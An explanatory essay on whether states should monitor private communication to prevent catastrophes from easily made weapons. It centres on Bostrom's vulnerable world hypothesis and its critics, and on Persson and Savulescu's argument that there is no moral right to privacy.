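# Private communication and state oversight when technologies can cause catastrophe

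## Unmonitored communication and protection from catastrophe

Unmonitored communication is communication that no government listens to, reads or records. Liberal democracies have generally treated it as normal, except for people the authorities have some reason to suspect. Ethicists and political philosophers debate what should happen to this arrangement if technologies spread that let one person, or a few, kill millions. States might then need to see far more of what people say and do, which would conflict with people's rights against being watched.

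Suppose a microbiologist with ordinary training finds that she can make a contagious virus deadly enough to kill millions, using equipment that any small laboratory owns. Her government can read every message sent in the country and has a camera over every laboratory bench. If it watches, an official may notice what she is growing and send the police before she finishes. But the government will also have read the messages of millions of people who were never going to hurt anyone, including the journalists and opposition politicians who want it out of office. If it does not watch, officials may first learn of the virus when patients arrive in hospital.

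In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes hypothetical amateur biology tools that might one day let anyone with basic training in biology kill millions. He leaves open whether technological progress will lead to a discovery that devastates civilisation unless states become far better at preventing people from causing such harm. Several democracies already intercept and store internet and telephone traffic on a very large scale, though no government has a camera over every laboratory bench.

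### What surveillance includes

The word "surveillance" covers several acts that can happen separately, and people arguing about it sometimes defend one act against an objection to another. In the case above, the state collects the microbiologist's messages when it copies them onto its own servers. It accesses them when an official, or perhaps a program, reads them. It acts on them when the police come to her door. It keeps them if the copies are still on the servers ten years later, when a different government may control them.

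Königs (2022), in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, makes most of these distinctions, treating collection, access and use as separate grounds for concern. Storage should also be considered separately, because a system that scanned messages and deleted them within a second would be very different from one that kept a permanent archive.

Intercepting communications used to require people to listen to them. By one estimate that Königs cites, roughly one East German in thirty served as an informer. Modern agencies collect data automatically, and people look at only a small proportion of it. It is disputed whether a program "reads" a message in any sense that matters. Königs agrees with the philosopher Kevin Macnish that a machine processing a message differs significantly from a person reading it, because the machine does not understand the words. That claim was easier to defend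 in early 2022 than it is now, when software can summarise a conversation and assess what the speakers intend. Even so, if a program discards an innocent message, nobody at the agency has seen it, whereas a person who had read it might remember it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether collecting information without reading it takes away any privacy. Königs avoids the dispute by giving each side its own term. A person loses *access privacy* only when someone reads or observes her information, but she loses *control privacy* as soon as she no longer controls who can obtain it. In Macnish's example, a woman leaves her diary on a table in a coffee shop, and a stranger has it for thirty minutes before returning it unopened. She loses control privacy for those thirty minutes but keeps her access privacy. A state that stores everyone's email and opens almost none of it resembles the stranger,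 except that it keeps the email.

Surveillance also differs in whom it covers. Targeted surveillance monitors particular people or places on stated grounds, usually with a warrant, as when a judge lets the police tap the microbiologist's phone after a colleague reports her. Bulk surveillance collects the communications or data of many people without prior suspicion of each, as when an agency copies all the traffic on a cable that carries her messages. This is bulk surveillance even if the agency is looking for people like her.

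Most police work starts after a crime. Officers investigate, courts punish offenders, and the prospect of punishment deters others. *Preventive policing* stops crimes before they happen. In Bostrom's demanding version, states would monitor people and intervene in real time, reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for any individual or small group to carry out a seriously illegal act. Catastrophic weapons strengthen the case for prevention because punishment does not deter an attacker who is willing to die, and a conviction after an epidemic does not undo the harm.

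Police can prevent an attack without bulk surveillance, as when an informer breaks up a plot by watching a few people. But the aim of prevention encourages bulk surveillance, because police can get a warrant against someone only if something has already drawn their attention to her. If a microbiologist is planning an attack alone and has told nobody, police may have no grounds for a warrant.

### Communication and work

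A state can oversee communication by monitoring messages, calls and searches, or oversee work by monitoring laboratories, purchases of materials and equipment, and the use of large amounts of computing. Bostrom's examples of overseeing work in biology are background checks on the staff of some laboratories and a rule that only a few closely monitored companies may make DNA to order, so that not everyone can buy a machine that does it.

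Overseeing work such as DNA synthesis affects far fewer people than monitoring communication, because nearly everyone sends messages and very few people order DNA. It also reveals less about them, since a company that checks its DNA orders learns what its customers are building but little about their marriages or how they vote.

Communication and work overlap. An emailed order for a piece of DNA is both a message and a purchase, and a web search for a laboratory method belongs about equally to both categories. Oversight of work can also become thorough enough to cover communication. Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, not the company carrying it. Bostrom points out that a state with cameras on everyone would not need to break this encryption, because the cameras would show what people typed and what appeared on their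 screens.

Oversight of dangerous work helps only if the work needs something an inspector can find, such as a rare material, a special machine or a large building. The closer a weapon comes to needing only knowledge and common supplies, the less there is to inspect, and the more the state's attention shifts to what people read and tell each other.

### Moral rights and legal rights

A moral right is a claim that people have on others whether or not any law recognises it. A legal right is one that the law grants and that a court can usually enforce. If a parliament abolished the legal right to private correspondence, people who believe in the moral right would say it had wronged its citizens. Someone who thinks there is no such moral right may still want the legal one, for instance because she expects officials to misuse what they read.

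Several well-known legal texts protect private communication, all of which allow exceptions. Article 17 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966, in force since 1976) protects people against "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with their privacy, family, home or correspondence, which leaves room for interference that is lawful and not arbitrary. Article 8 of the *European Convention on Human Rights* gives everyone a right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence, but permits a public authority to interfere where the law provides for it and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes that include national security, public safety and the prevention of crime. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" and requires a warrant to rest on probable cause and describe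 the place to be searched.

Article 4 of the Covenant lets a state depart from some of its obligations during an officially proclaimed emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. The state must tell the other parties to the treaty which provisions it has set aside and why. Some rights stay in force regardless, including the right to life, freedom from torture and slavery, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion. Article 17, which protects privacy, is not one of them. Under these conditions, a government that faced a real prospect of mass death could therefore read letters that the treaty would otherwise forbid it to read.

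Companies now carry and store most private messages, so it matters whether the right to privacy protects people against them too. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 16* (1988), an official interpretation of Article 17, extends the protection to interference by private persons and organisations as well as by the state. The comment predates the web, and the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, has urged the committee to replace it with one that covers newer technology.

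Two tests recur in both the legal and the moral arguments. *Necessity* requires that no less intrusive measure would achieve the same end. *Proportionality* requires that a measure's harm not be excessive relative to its benefit. A threat to millions of lives weighs heavily in favor of a measure's proportionality, but it does not by itself show that a less intrusive measure would fail.

### How the question arose

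Physicists faced an early form of this problem in the 1930s. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade the colleagues most likely to have the same idea not to publish anything about it. Bostrom illustrates the dilemma this kind of secrecy creates with an imagined history in which a nuclear bomb is easy to make. A discoverer who keeps his reasons to himself will convince few colleagues to stop publishing, but explaining them spreads the knowledge he wants to contain.

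The United States went on to build the bomb in closed laboratories such as Los Alamos, but the Soviet Union, with help from spies inside the project, tested its own in 1949. Bostrom judges that it would have needed no more than another year or two without the spies. Controlling materials has worked better than controlling information. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. With the help of treaties, the number of states with nuclear weapons has stayed at nine, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one.

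Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* that this kind of protection was coming to an end. He wrote that the weapons of the twentieth century had required rare materials, closely guarded information or large-scale programmes. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require none of these, so individuals and small groups would for the first time be able to cause destruction on that scale. He called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and thought it was made worse by the ability of such organisms and machines to copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes off once. He gave the example of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with bombs over seventeen years, and said we were lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

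Joy rejected the idea of building defences against each technology because he thought that shields strong enough to work would be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He instead proposed *relinquishment*, in which people would agree not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue certain kinds of knowledge. His precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons and the 1972 international convention that then banned them.

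Checking compliance with such an agreement would mean some loss of privacy. Nuclear weapons work had been fairly easy to tell apart from civilian work, and radioactivity revealed the tests. The new technologies would be commercial from the start, and the same kinds of firm would do both harmless and forbidden research. Joy concluded that inspectors would need a system like the one for biological weapons, "but on an unprecedented scale", covering cyberspace as well as physical sites, although the 1972 convention on biological weapons had no inspection system when he wrote. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action, but thought that the need to protect everyone would have to prevail.

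Joy was mostly thinking of research and trade secrets, and he did not propose that the state should read private letters. He also relied on scientists to swear to a code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it. He thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but nobody has made one. His worry about engineered disease has held up better, and most of the later argument uses it as the standard example.

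Seventeen months after the essay, the attacks of 11 September 2001 made surveillance against small groups an urgent policy matter. The United States gave its government special powers, and Macnish and Henschke (2023) observe in *The Ethics of Surveillance in Times of Emergency* that these powers have outlasted the enemy that prompted them. They connect this with *function creep*, the use of a power or system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents showing how much data the agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were collecting in bulk. Much of the recent philosophy of surveillance responds to what he revealed.

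The Covid-19 pandemic gave democracies some experience of monitoring people in response to mass death. Governments offered phone apps that traced contacts, and Macnish and Henschke describe how some people came to think of surveillance as care rather than control. But tracing infections is only partly comparable to looking for someone like the microbiologist, who, unlike a virus, can hide their intentions and change their plans if they learn that someone is looking for them.

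Advanced AI affects this debate in three ways. It may give expert help to people who could not otherwise make a weapon. It reduces the labor needed to read private communication on a mass scale. In the most intensive system that Bostrom imagines, programs interpret what everyone is doing and pass only the suspicious cases to a human officer. People have also begun to confide in AI systems, and the companies whose computers run those systems may be able to read the conversations.

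### The main positions

Several positions have come out of this history, and a person can hold more than one. One is that only comprehensive monitoring could prevent disaster if weapons like the microbiologist's became easy to make. Bostrom reaches this conclusion for some scenarios but doesn't say whether states should, all things considered, build such a system. A few philosophers go further and deny that anyone has a moral right against being monitored, although Königs notes that wholehearted support for large-scale surveillance is rare in the field. Their opponents answer that people who know the state may be listening cannot think freely or govern themselves, so a free society needs communication that nobody monitors. Others worry less about the monitoring itself than about future officeholders using surveillance powers against critics and rivals. Some think states don't have to choose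 between preventing catastrophe and keeping communication private, because they could monitor dangerous materials and laboratories, or use tools that reveal only dangerous activity.

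## The argument that spreading destructive power requires comprehensive monitoring

### Easy nukes

Bostrom begins with the lucky fact that the materials for a nuclear bomb are so hard to produce, which nobody knew when Szilard thought of the chain reaction. In a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

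In Bostrom's scenario, the US government takes Szilard's warning seriously and bans nuclear physics outside its own secure laboratories. It keeps its reasons secret, but the dismissed physicists speculate about them, and some work them out. A few tell their colleagues to show that they know. Scientists abroad also discover how to make the bomb. The government then tries to get rid of the bomb's ingredients, but no modern society can do without metal, and pieces of glass lie everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy one city after another. The survivors live without glass or electricity, under a regime of paid informers, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

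Nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make, but the next discovery may make destruction easy. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) imagines a planet whose air is carbon dioxide, which puts fires out, and whose sand is magnesium grains with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. Then one of them learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a very hot spark. Burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire feeds itself and spreads across the sand. The planet's scientists would have thought this absurd until they understood the chemistry.

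Nielsen argues that the absence of an accidental catastrophe so far does not show that an easy one is impossible on Earth. Accidents produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand a subject can search where the danger is. His example makes it hard to rule out a discovery on Earth that would make catastrophe easy, though it does not make one likely.

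### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses this phrase for a world order with three features:

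1. States cannot monitor people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where states' vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

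Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's 8 billion people is 1.2 billion. As a share of the population, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know how bad a disaster must be to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He presumes that even people very suspicious of government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

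Several kinds of technology could make the hypothesis true. Some would tempt states to strike first, and others would reward millions of people for doing small damage that adds up. Monitoring citizens would do little to prevent a first strike, and Bostrom thinks stronger policing at home might make wars between states worse. The case for monitoring everyone rests mainly on what he calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilisation under present conditions.

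Under this definition, the more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still make the world vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same five people could in a year make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, the world would count as vulnerable. Bostrom thinks civilisation would then probably last only a few years. He points out that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

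### Why he expects other defences to fall short

Bostrom supports Joy's idea of relinquishment for particular lines of research, such as laser methods of enriching uranium, and wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones. But a general halt to invention would mean permanent stagnation, which he considers a catastrophe in itself, and if nobody ever finds a defence against a technology, slowing its development only delays the danger.

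As "easy nukes" illustrates, secrecy fails because someone else can rediscover whatever a government suppresses, and because someone is almost certain to publish a secret if enough people each have some chance of doing so. Restricting materials cannot work if the ingredients are already in every kitchen or factory, and deterrence fails against attackers willing to die.

The remaining possibility is to change the attackers' motives. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, that would be 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion. He estimates that halving this number, through better psychiatric care or less fanaticism, would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the danger, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. Halving it would save civilisation only if devastation took more than 4,000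 attackers but no more than 8,000.

His estimate assumes that the number of attackers required is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten between one and 8,000. That range covers nearly four factors of ten, so the stretch from 4,000 to 8,000 accounts for about 8 per cent of the possibilities. A police force that stopped half of all attackers would therefore also remove only about 8 per cent of the danger, while one that stopped 99 per cent would leave 80 attackers and remove about half of it. For this reason, Bostrom asks for extremely reliable preventive policing and treats targeted measures such as background checks in laboratories as useful but partial.

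### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive monitoring with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and software identifies what the wearer is doing from her hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, and can send an inspector, a drone or armed police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as they do in most rooms and vehicles.

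The system has some protections for privacy. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until an investigation needs them. Other programs and people monitor the officers for signs of abuse. In one variation, a hundred randomly chosen citizens see an anonymised recording, and the authorities receive it in full only if at least ten think it needs a closer look. On Königs's distinction, a wearer would keep much of her access privacy, since people would see only what the software had flagged, but she would have almost no control privacy. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of the full range of ways a state could use such a system.

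Bostrom suggests that monitoring everyone continuously might soon be affordable. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, he writes, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. That would come to around $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. The claim seems to rely on GDP adjusted for differences in prices between countries, because $140 is less than 1 per cent only if world GDP per head exceeds $14,000, and at market exchange rates it was nearer $11,000 in 2019. Using market rates would put the cost slightly above 1 per cent, which hardly affects his argument. The $140 is a hypothetical price, not an estimate, and Bostrom expects that savings on ordinary crime, courts and prisons would plausibly exceed the expense.

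Without comprehensive monitoring, a frightened government might do something cruder. Bostrom mentions locking people up whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 per cent chance that they will try to destroy a city. Near that threshold, the government would imprison about a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He expects the public would strongly support this after the loss of a few great cities. A milder option would put tags only on people already on a list, but it would miss any attacker not on it.

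### Building the system early, and the states that refuse

Bostrom argues that there may not be time to build a monitoring system after a specific danger appears, although most people who accept the rest of his argument would still prefer to wait. A system like the Panopticon would take many years to build and would need political support, but the warning could be as short as a few hours. For example, a laboratory might publish a paper in *Science*, and the following week a blogger might explain how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. Bostrom also doesn't trust governments to act quickly once a danger is obvious. Everyone recognized the threat of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

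Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this is dangerous, and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez on a system of cameras in every home that the police may switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could use them against its citizens. Bostrom answers that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He also thinks some added risk of totalitarian rule might be worth accepting, a judgement that critics of surveillance powers reject.

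A system left unused would also be hard to make reliable. Bostrom says that nobody could make it fully reliable overnight, and its operators would learn to do so mainly by running it. They could practise on burglary and fraud, and he counts less crime among the benefits. But then the state would be monitoring everyone all the time instead of holding the system in reserve.

The argument also applies to states that reject monitoring. If one release of a pathogen anywhere could kill billions, a country that left its laboratories and citizens unwatched would endanger all the others. Bostrom writes that a state that refused the necessary safeguards, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, "would be a delinquent member of the international community". He compares such a state, even one whose institutions otherwise work well, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He also says that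 effective global governance could compel such states to comply, as could a sufficiently dominant superpower acting alone in an emergency.

This conclusion, Bostrom's harshest, applies only to a technology with which a single malicious person could cause a pandemic that kills billions. Even then, other states may demand surveillance "or whatever other mechanisms are necessary" to prevent misuse with near-perfect reliability, so a country that achieved the same result by other means would owe its neighbours nothing more. Bostrom's argument does not justify calling a state delinquent today for protecting private correspondence.

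### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom says that his analysis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards that as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Readers often take him to be recommending the Panopticon, but he leaves others to weigh this reason against several objections, including that surveillance would help despots and might produce conformity.

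Bostrom's wording does invite the misreading. He writes in the summary of policy implications at the start of the paper that a *general* capacity to deal with easy weapons of mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and that in some scenarios this would have to exist before the weapon does. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok pointed to this passage when readers accused him of exaggerating Bostrom's position. But the word "general" limits the claim to defences that would work against the whole range of possible weapons of this kind, so a narrower defence might still work against a particular one.

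### Persson and Savulescu on liberal democracies

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had already made a more directly political argument in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). According to Kaj Sotala's *Book review* (2012), they hold that human morality evolved to support cooperation in small groups and is poorly suited to dangers that require sacrifices for strangers. They add that destroying things is easier than creating them, so a few terrorists with weapons of mass destruction could do more damage than any equally small group could repair. They conclude that people, chiefly in liberal democracies, should be ready to give up privacy to stop such terrorists, and they deny that any moral right to privacy rules this out.

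Their longer-term remedy is "moral enhancement", changing people's moral dispositions by biological means. Bostrom expects this to help little against a weapon that one person can use, because the number of willing attackers would have to fall almost to zero. He grants that a somewhat kinder population might find it easier to agree on strong institutions. Sotala notes that the book proposes few concrete methods of enhancement. Until someone invents them, prevention would have to rely mostly on surveillance.

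The two arguments justify surveillance by very different stakes. Persson and Savulescu are concerned with terrorism, including attacks that might destroy part of a city. Bostrom considers even the attacks of 11 September 2001 insignificant by the standards of his paper. Sotala objects that a society without privacy could become so fearful and conformist that its unhappiness would outweigh the suffering from several nuclear terrorist attacks. One can find this plausible as an answer to *Unfit for the Future* and still doubt that it answers Bostrom's argument about 1.2 billion deaths. However, a government can point to terrorists who have sought such weapons, while nobody has yet discovered a technology of the kind Bostrom calls a black ball.

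### How reliable the monitoring would have to be

Bostrom asks for "extremely high reliability" without giving a number, but one can be calculated from his assumption about the apocalyptic residual. Suppose that all 8,000 of its members attempt an attack, that the attempts are independent, and that a single success would destroy civilisation. If the authorities stop each attempt with probability *r*, the chance that they stop all of them is *r*^8000.

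| Chance of stopping each attempt | Successes to expect from 8,000 attempts | Chance that none succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 92% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 99.2% |

For a 99 per cent chance of surviving one set of attackers, *r* must be about 99.9999 per cent, which means missing no more than one attempt in roughly 800,000. If every generation produced another 8,000 attackers, the chance of surviving ten generations at the same *r* would be about 90 per cent.

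The calculation supports Bostrom's argument in one respect, because ordinary surveillance would fall far short of this standard. A police force that relies on tips and warrants would miss too much, and so would a programme that read everyone's email but never saw what they did at a workbench. If a weapon like this existed, modest increases in surveillance would reduce people's privacy somewhat and leave them almost as exposed as before.

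It also counts against Bostrom, because his Panopticon would have to meet the same standard. Its software would have to recognise preparations for a new kind of attack by people trying to hide them, and its officers would have to respond correctly nearly every time. Even if it stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts, civilisation would almost certainly be lost, and people would have lived under total surveillance without being saved by it. Bostrom says that monitoring could plausibly deal with "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 vulnerabilities, depending on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether observers can tell them from innocent work. He does not promise that it would handle the worst cases.

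A slow and visible attack would be much easier to detect. If an attacker had to take six separate steps in view of the cameras, and the system had an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising each one, only one attacker in a million would get through. Independence is a generous assumption, though, since someone who has learned to fool the software at one step can probably fool it at the next.

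The result is also very sensitive to how much harm each successful attack does. If each attacker could kill at most a million people, it would take 1,200 successes to kill 1.2 billion, so a system that stopped a little more than 85 per cent of the 8,000 attempts would keep the death toll below Bostrom's threshold. Losing a thousand cities would still be a catastrophe, and the world economy might collapse well before that point. But whether the system must stop about 85 per cent of attempts or 99.9999 per cent depends on how destructive the future weapon is, which nobody can know in advance.

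People who want to destroy civilisation may lack the ability to do it, and may be worse than average at long, careful projects. If only one in a thousand of the 8,000 ever made a competent attempt, there would be eight attempts, and the authorities would need to stop each with a probability of about 99.87 per cent. Many people who would consider mass murder also have a political aim, so a government could sometimes bargain with them or remove the grievance. Nobody has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale, which is some evidence that able and willing attackers are rare, but it is weaker evidence about a world where such an attack would take far less ability.

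Assuming that failures are independent, by contrast, is pessimistic. Suppose a system works perfectly except for a 1 per cent chance that some fault disables every camera at once. It stops 99 per cent of attempts on average, and civilisation has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. With independent failures at the same average rate, ruin would be certain. The requirement might therefore be less strict than the table suggests, but the danger would then be a single fault that attackers could find and share.

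### Whether other defences could replace it

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, doubts that the urn is a good model. He argues that technologies grow out of earlier ones, so researchers could map which inventions lead to which, identify the dangerous ones in advance and avoid inventing them. Governments could then act before a weapon existed, rather than only guard against its use. He accepts that such a map is a long way off, and offers it as an addition to Bostrom's proposals. It would also run into Szilard's dilemma, because a good map would help anyone looking for a dangerous technology.

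Ćirković also argues that the membership of the apocalyptic residual can change. He suspects that totalitarian rule creates some of these people, and names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, a surveillance system that drifted towards totalitarianism would create more of the people it was meant to catch. A novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect. By Bostrom's reasoning, even doubling the residual would increase the danger only modestly, so the effect would have to be very large to defeat his argument.

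Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, challenges the argument more broadly because he thinks dangerous technologies have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better masks or genetic improvements to the immune system could each end the threat from homemade pathogens, and people could protect themselves from easily made nuclear weapons by living further apart. If every dangerous technology has an antidote, developing many technologies at once makes the antidote more likely to arrive before the danger or together with it. Developing them quickly also helps, because it shortens any period in which people have the weapon but not the defence. Tabarrok therefore favours rapid and free technological progress, whereas Bostrom sees the danger as a reason to build up controls.

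A reader's comment on Tabarrok's essay points out that inventing a defence does not put it in place. An attacker needs to release a virus only once, in one location, whereas a vaccine has to reach people everywhere before the virus does. Tabarrok replied that what matters is relative cost, so a virus costing five dollars per infection might call for a vaccine at a dollar a dose, and that by an antidote he means something cheap and powerful enough to stop the threat. That definition makes it much bolder to assume that every dangerous technology has an antidote. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which considers a future where terrorists, among others, have access to advanced AI, is pessimistic about relying on defences because they would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction.

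Tabarrok also denies that a powerful state would use its surveillance for the intended purpose. Governments could end farm subsidies that economists have long considered wasteful, but nearly all keep paying them because a small, well-organised group benefits. He thinks a world government would serve the general interest no better, and might develop dangerous weapons itself to stay in power. Bostrom writes that with effective global governance the solution to some of these problems "becomes trivial", since the government can forbid the destructive act. One of Tabarrok's readers replied in Bostrom's defence that a trivial solution can still go unused. That is true, but Bostrom's argument then establishes only that a state needs to be able to see everything, and such a state might still fail to act on what it sees.

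A commenter on Tabarrok's essay answered his point about antidotes by appealing to the definition of a Type-1 vulnerability, which exists only if the technology would devastate civilisation by default. If masks and vaccines could prevent that, the world would not be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. When Bostrom supposes that the world is vulnerable, he already supposes that such defences fail, which leaves something like mass surveillance. Tabarrok objected that this makes the need for surveillance true by definition.

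Both of them have a point. The definition protects Bostrom's conditional claim, but only by narrowing the range of cases it covers. Every effective vaccine or protective mask makes a given weapon less likely to fall within that range, which weakens the reason for monitoring everyone. Bostrom also allows that a good enough defence can close a vulnerability. A state that built the Panopticon against a particular pathogen would lose that justification once everyone was immune, although it might keep the cameras in case another pathogen emerged.

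## Whether there is a moral right not to be monitored

A government that kept its cameras running after a pathogen was no longer dangerous might harm people by misusing the recordings. It would wrong the people whose recordings it never misused only if they have a moral right not to be monitored. Without such a right, the government only has to weigh the harms and benefits of surveillance. If people do have the right, the government also owes each of them a justification, and a slightly better outcome overall may not be enough.

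As Rickless noted in *The Right to Privacy Unveiled* (2007), most philosophers and legal theorists who have considered the question believe in a moral right to privacy, but they agree on very little about what it is. Persson and Savulescu denied in *Unfit for the Future* that any such right exists, which helped their political case for surveillance. They have since defended this position against several critics.

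### Learning as something that happens to a person

Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, stress that they deny only a moral right. They accept that a legal right to privacy may serve the common good. They are sceptical of moral rights in general, but for the sake of argument they grant people rights over their bodies and possessions, and claim that a right to privacy would still not follow. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

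1. A moral right to privacy would be a right that other people not acquire, or keep, certain true beliefs about us.
2. If we have a right against other people, they have a matching duty to us.
3. People can have duties only about what they can voluntarily do or refrain from doing.
4. Acquiring a belief is not something people do voluntarily. It happens to them, as an effect of what they see, hear or read.
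5. So nobody can have a duty not to acquire a belief about us, and we have no moral right to privacy.

Someone who walks down a street with her eyes open cannot help learning what the people around her look like. She can shut her eyes, but that is an act, whereas the learning happens to her. Persson and Savulescu compare the learning to a frightened person's pounding heart. Nobody has a right that her heart not pound, because she cannot stop it, though others may have a right that she not run off and leave them in trouble, since she can usually stop herself from doing so.

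Persson and Savulescu also appeal to a thought experiment about God, whom Christians believe to be all-knowing and morally perfect. If people had a right to privacy, God would constantly violate it and so could not be morally perfect. But the idea of a being who is both all-knowing and morally perfect seems consistent. They conclude that knowing everything about people does not in itself wrong them. Acquiring the knowledge by bad means or using it badly can wrong them, but God need not do either.

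Other thought experiments involve a person who can read someone's whole mind by glancing into her eyes, and another who can see through walls. Their looks would affect bodies and houses no more than ordinary looks do, so they would violate no right over either. Ordinarily, skulls and walls hide our thoughts and what we do at home, so our rights over our bodies and houses also protect our privacy. Persson and Savulescu regard this protection as an accident of the limits of human senses.

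None of this makes all spying acceptable. They hold that someone who breaks into a house to read a diary violates a right, and that someone who uses the diary's contents for blackmail may violate one too. But they offer no general account of which ways of obtaining or using information are wrong.

The argument depends heavily on its definition of privacy. Dying is also something that happens to a person, but the right to life concerns killing, which is an act. A defender of privacy could similarly describe the right to privacy as a right against acts meant to find out what we keep to ourselves, which people can refrain from. Persson and Savulescu would answer that such a right concerns the means of getting information, which they already agree can be wrong. The disagreement is then about whether some means are wrong because they trespass on someone's body or property, or because they reveal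 what she wanted to keep private.

### Stalking and staring

Jan Christoph Bublitz, an early critic of the book, offered two counterexamples. In one, a man systematically follows someone around, which many legal systems prohibit as stalking. In the other, he gawks at a woman lying naked and helpless in the street. He seems to violate a right even if he doesn't touch her or anything she owns.

Persson and Savulescu think the gawker acts wrongly by exploiting the woman. They imagine a man accidentally transferring money into a stranger's bank account. In their view, the money now belongs to the stranger, who would violate no right by spending it on a car. She would still act wrongly, because she would be exploiting a situation she could have brought about only by violating his rights. The gawker likewise exploits a situation he could have brought about only by violating the woman's rights over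 her body.

On stalking, they point out that nobody has a moral right not to be looked at or walked behind for a moment, and they find it odd that the passage of time alone could create one. They suggest that being followed makes people uneasy because hardly anyone would take so much trouble without planning to do something to the person he follows. The state may therefore prohibit stalking as a precaution, just as it may restrict weapons because some owners will misuse them, though owning a weapon wrongs nobody.

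This explanation works less well for automated surveillance. A man who spends his evenings following one woman shows, by his effort, an interest in her that ought to worry her. A state that records the movements of every phone makes almost no effort to track any one person, so the recording is little evidence that officials have plans for that person. The comparison with weapons still applies, because the records could do great damage if misused. That danger gives people a reason to fear misuse, but it doesn't give them a claim against the recording itself.

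Guelke and Sorell, in *Violations of Privacy and Law*, explain stalking differently. Drawing on psychological studies, they find that stalking often leaves victims obsessively preoccupied with the stalker and what he will do next, and they argue that the value of privacy best explains this harm. A stalker can cause this harm even if he plans nothing further. But a victim who keeps wondering what he will do next is partly afraid of how he will use what he knows, so the finding is also compatible with Persson and Savulescu's view. The finding also does not apply to surveillance that people never notice.

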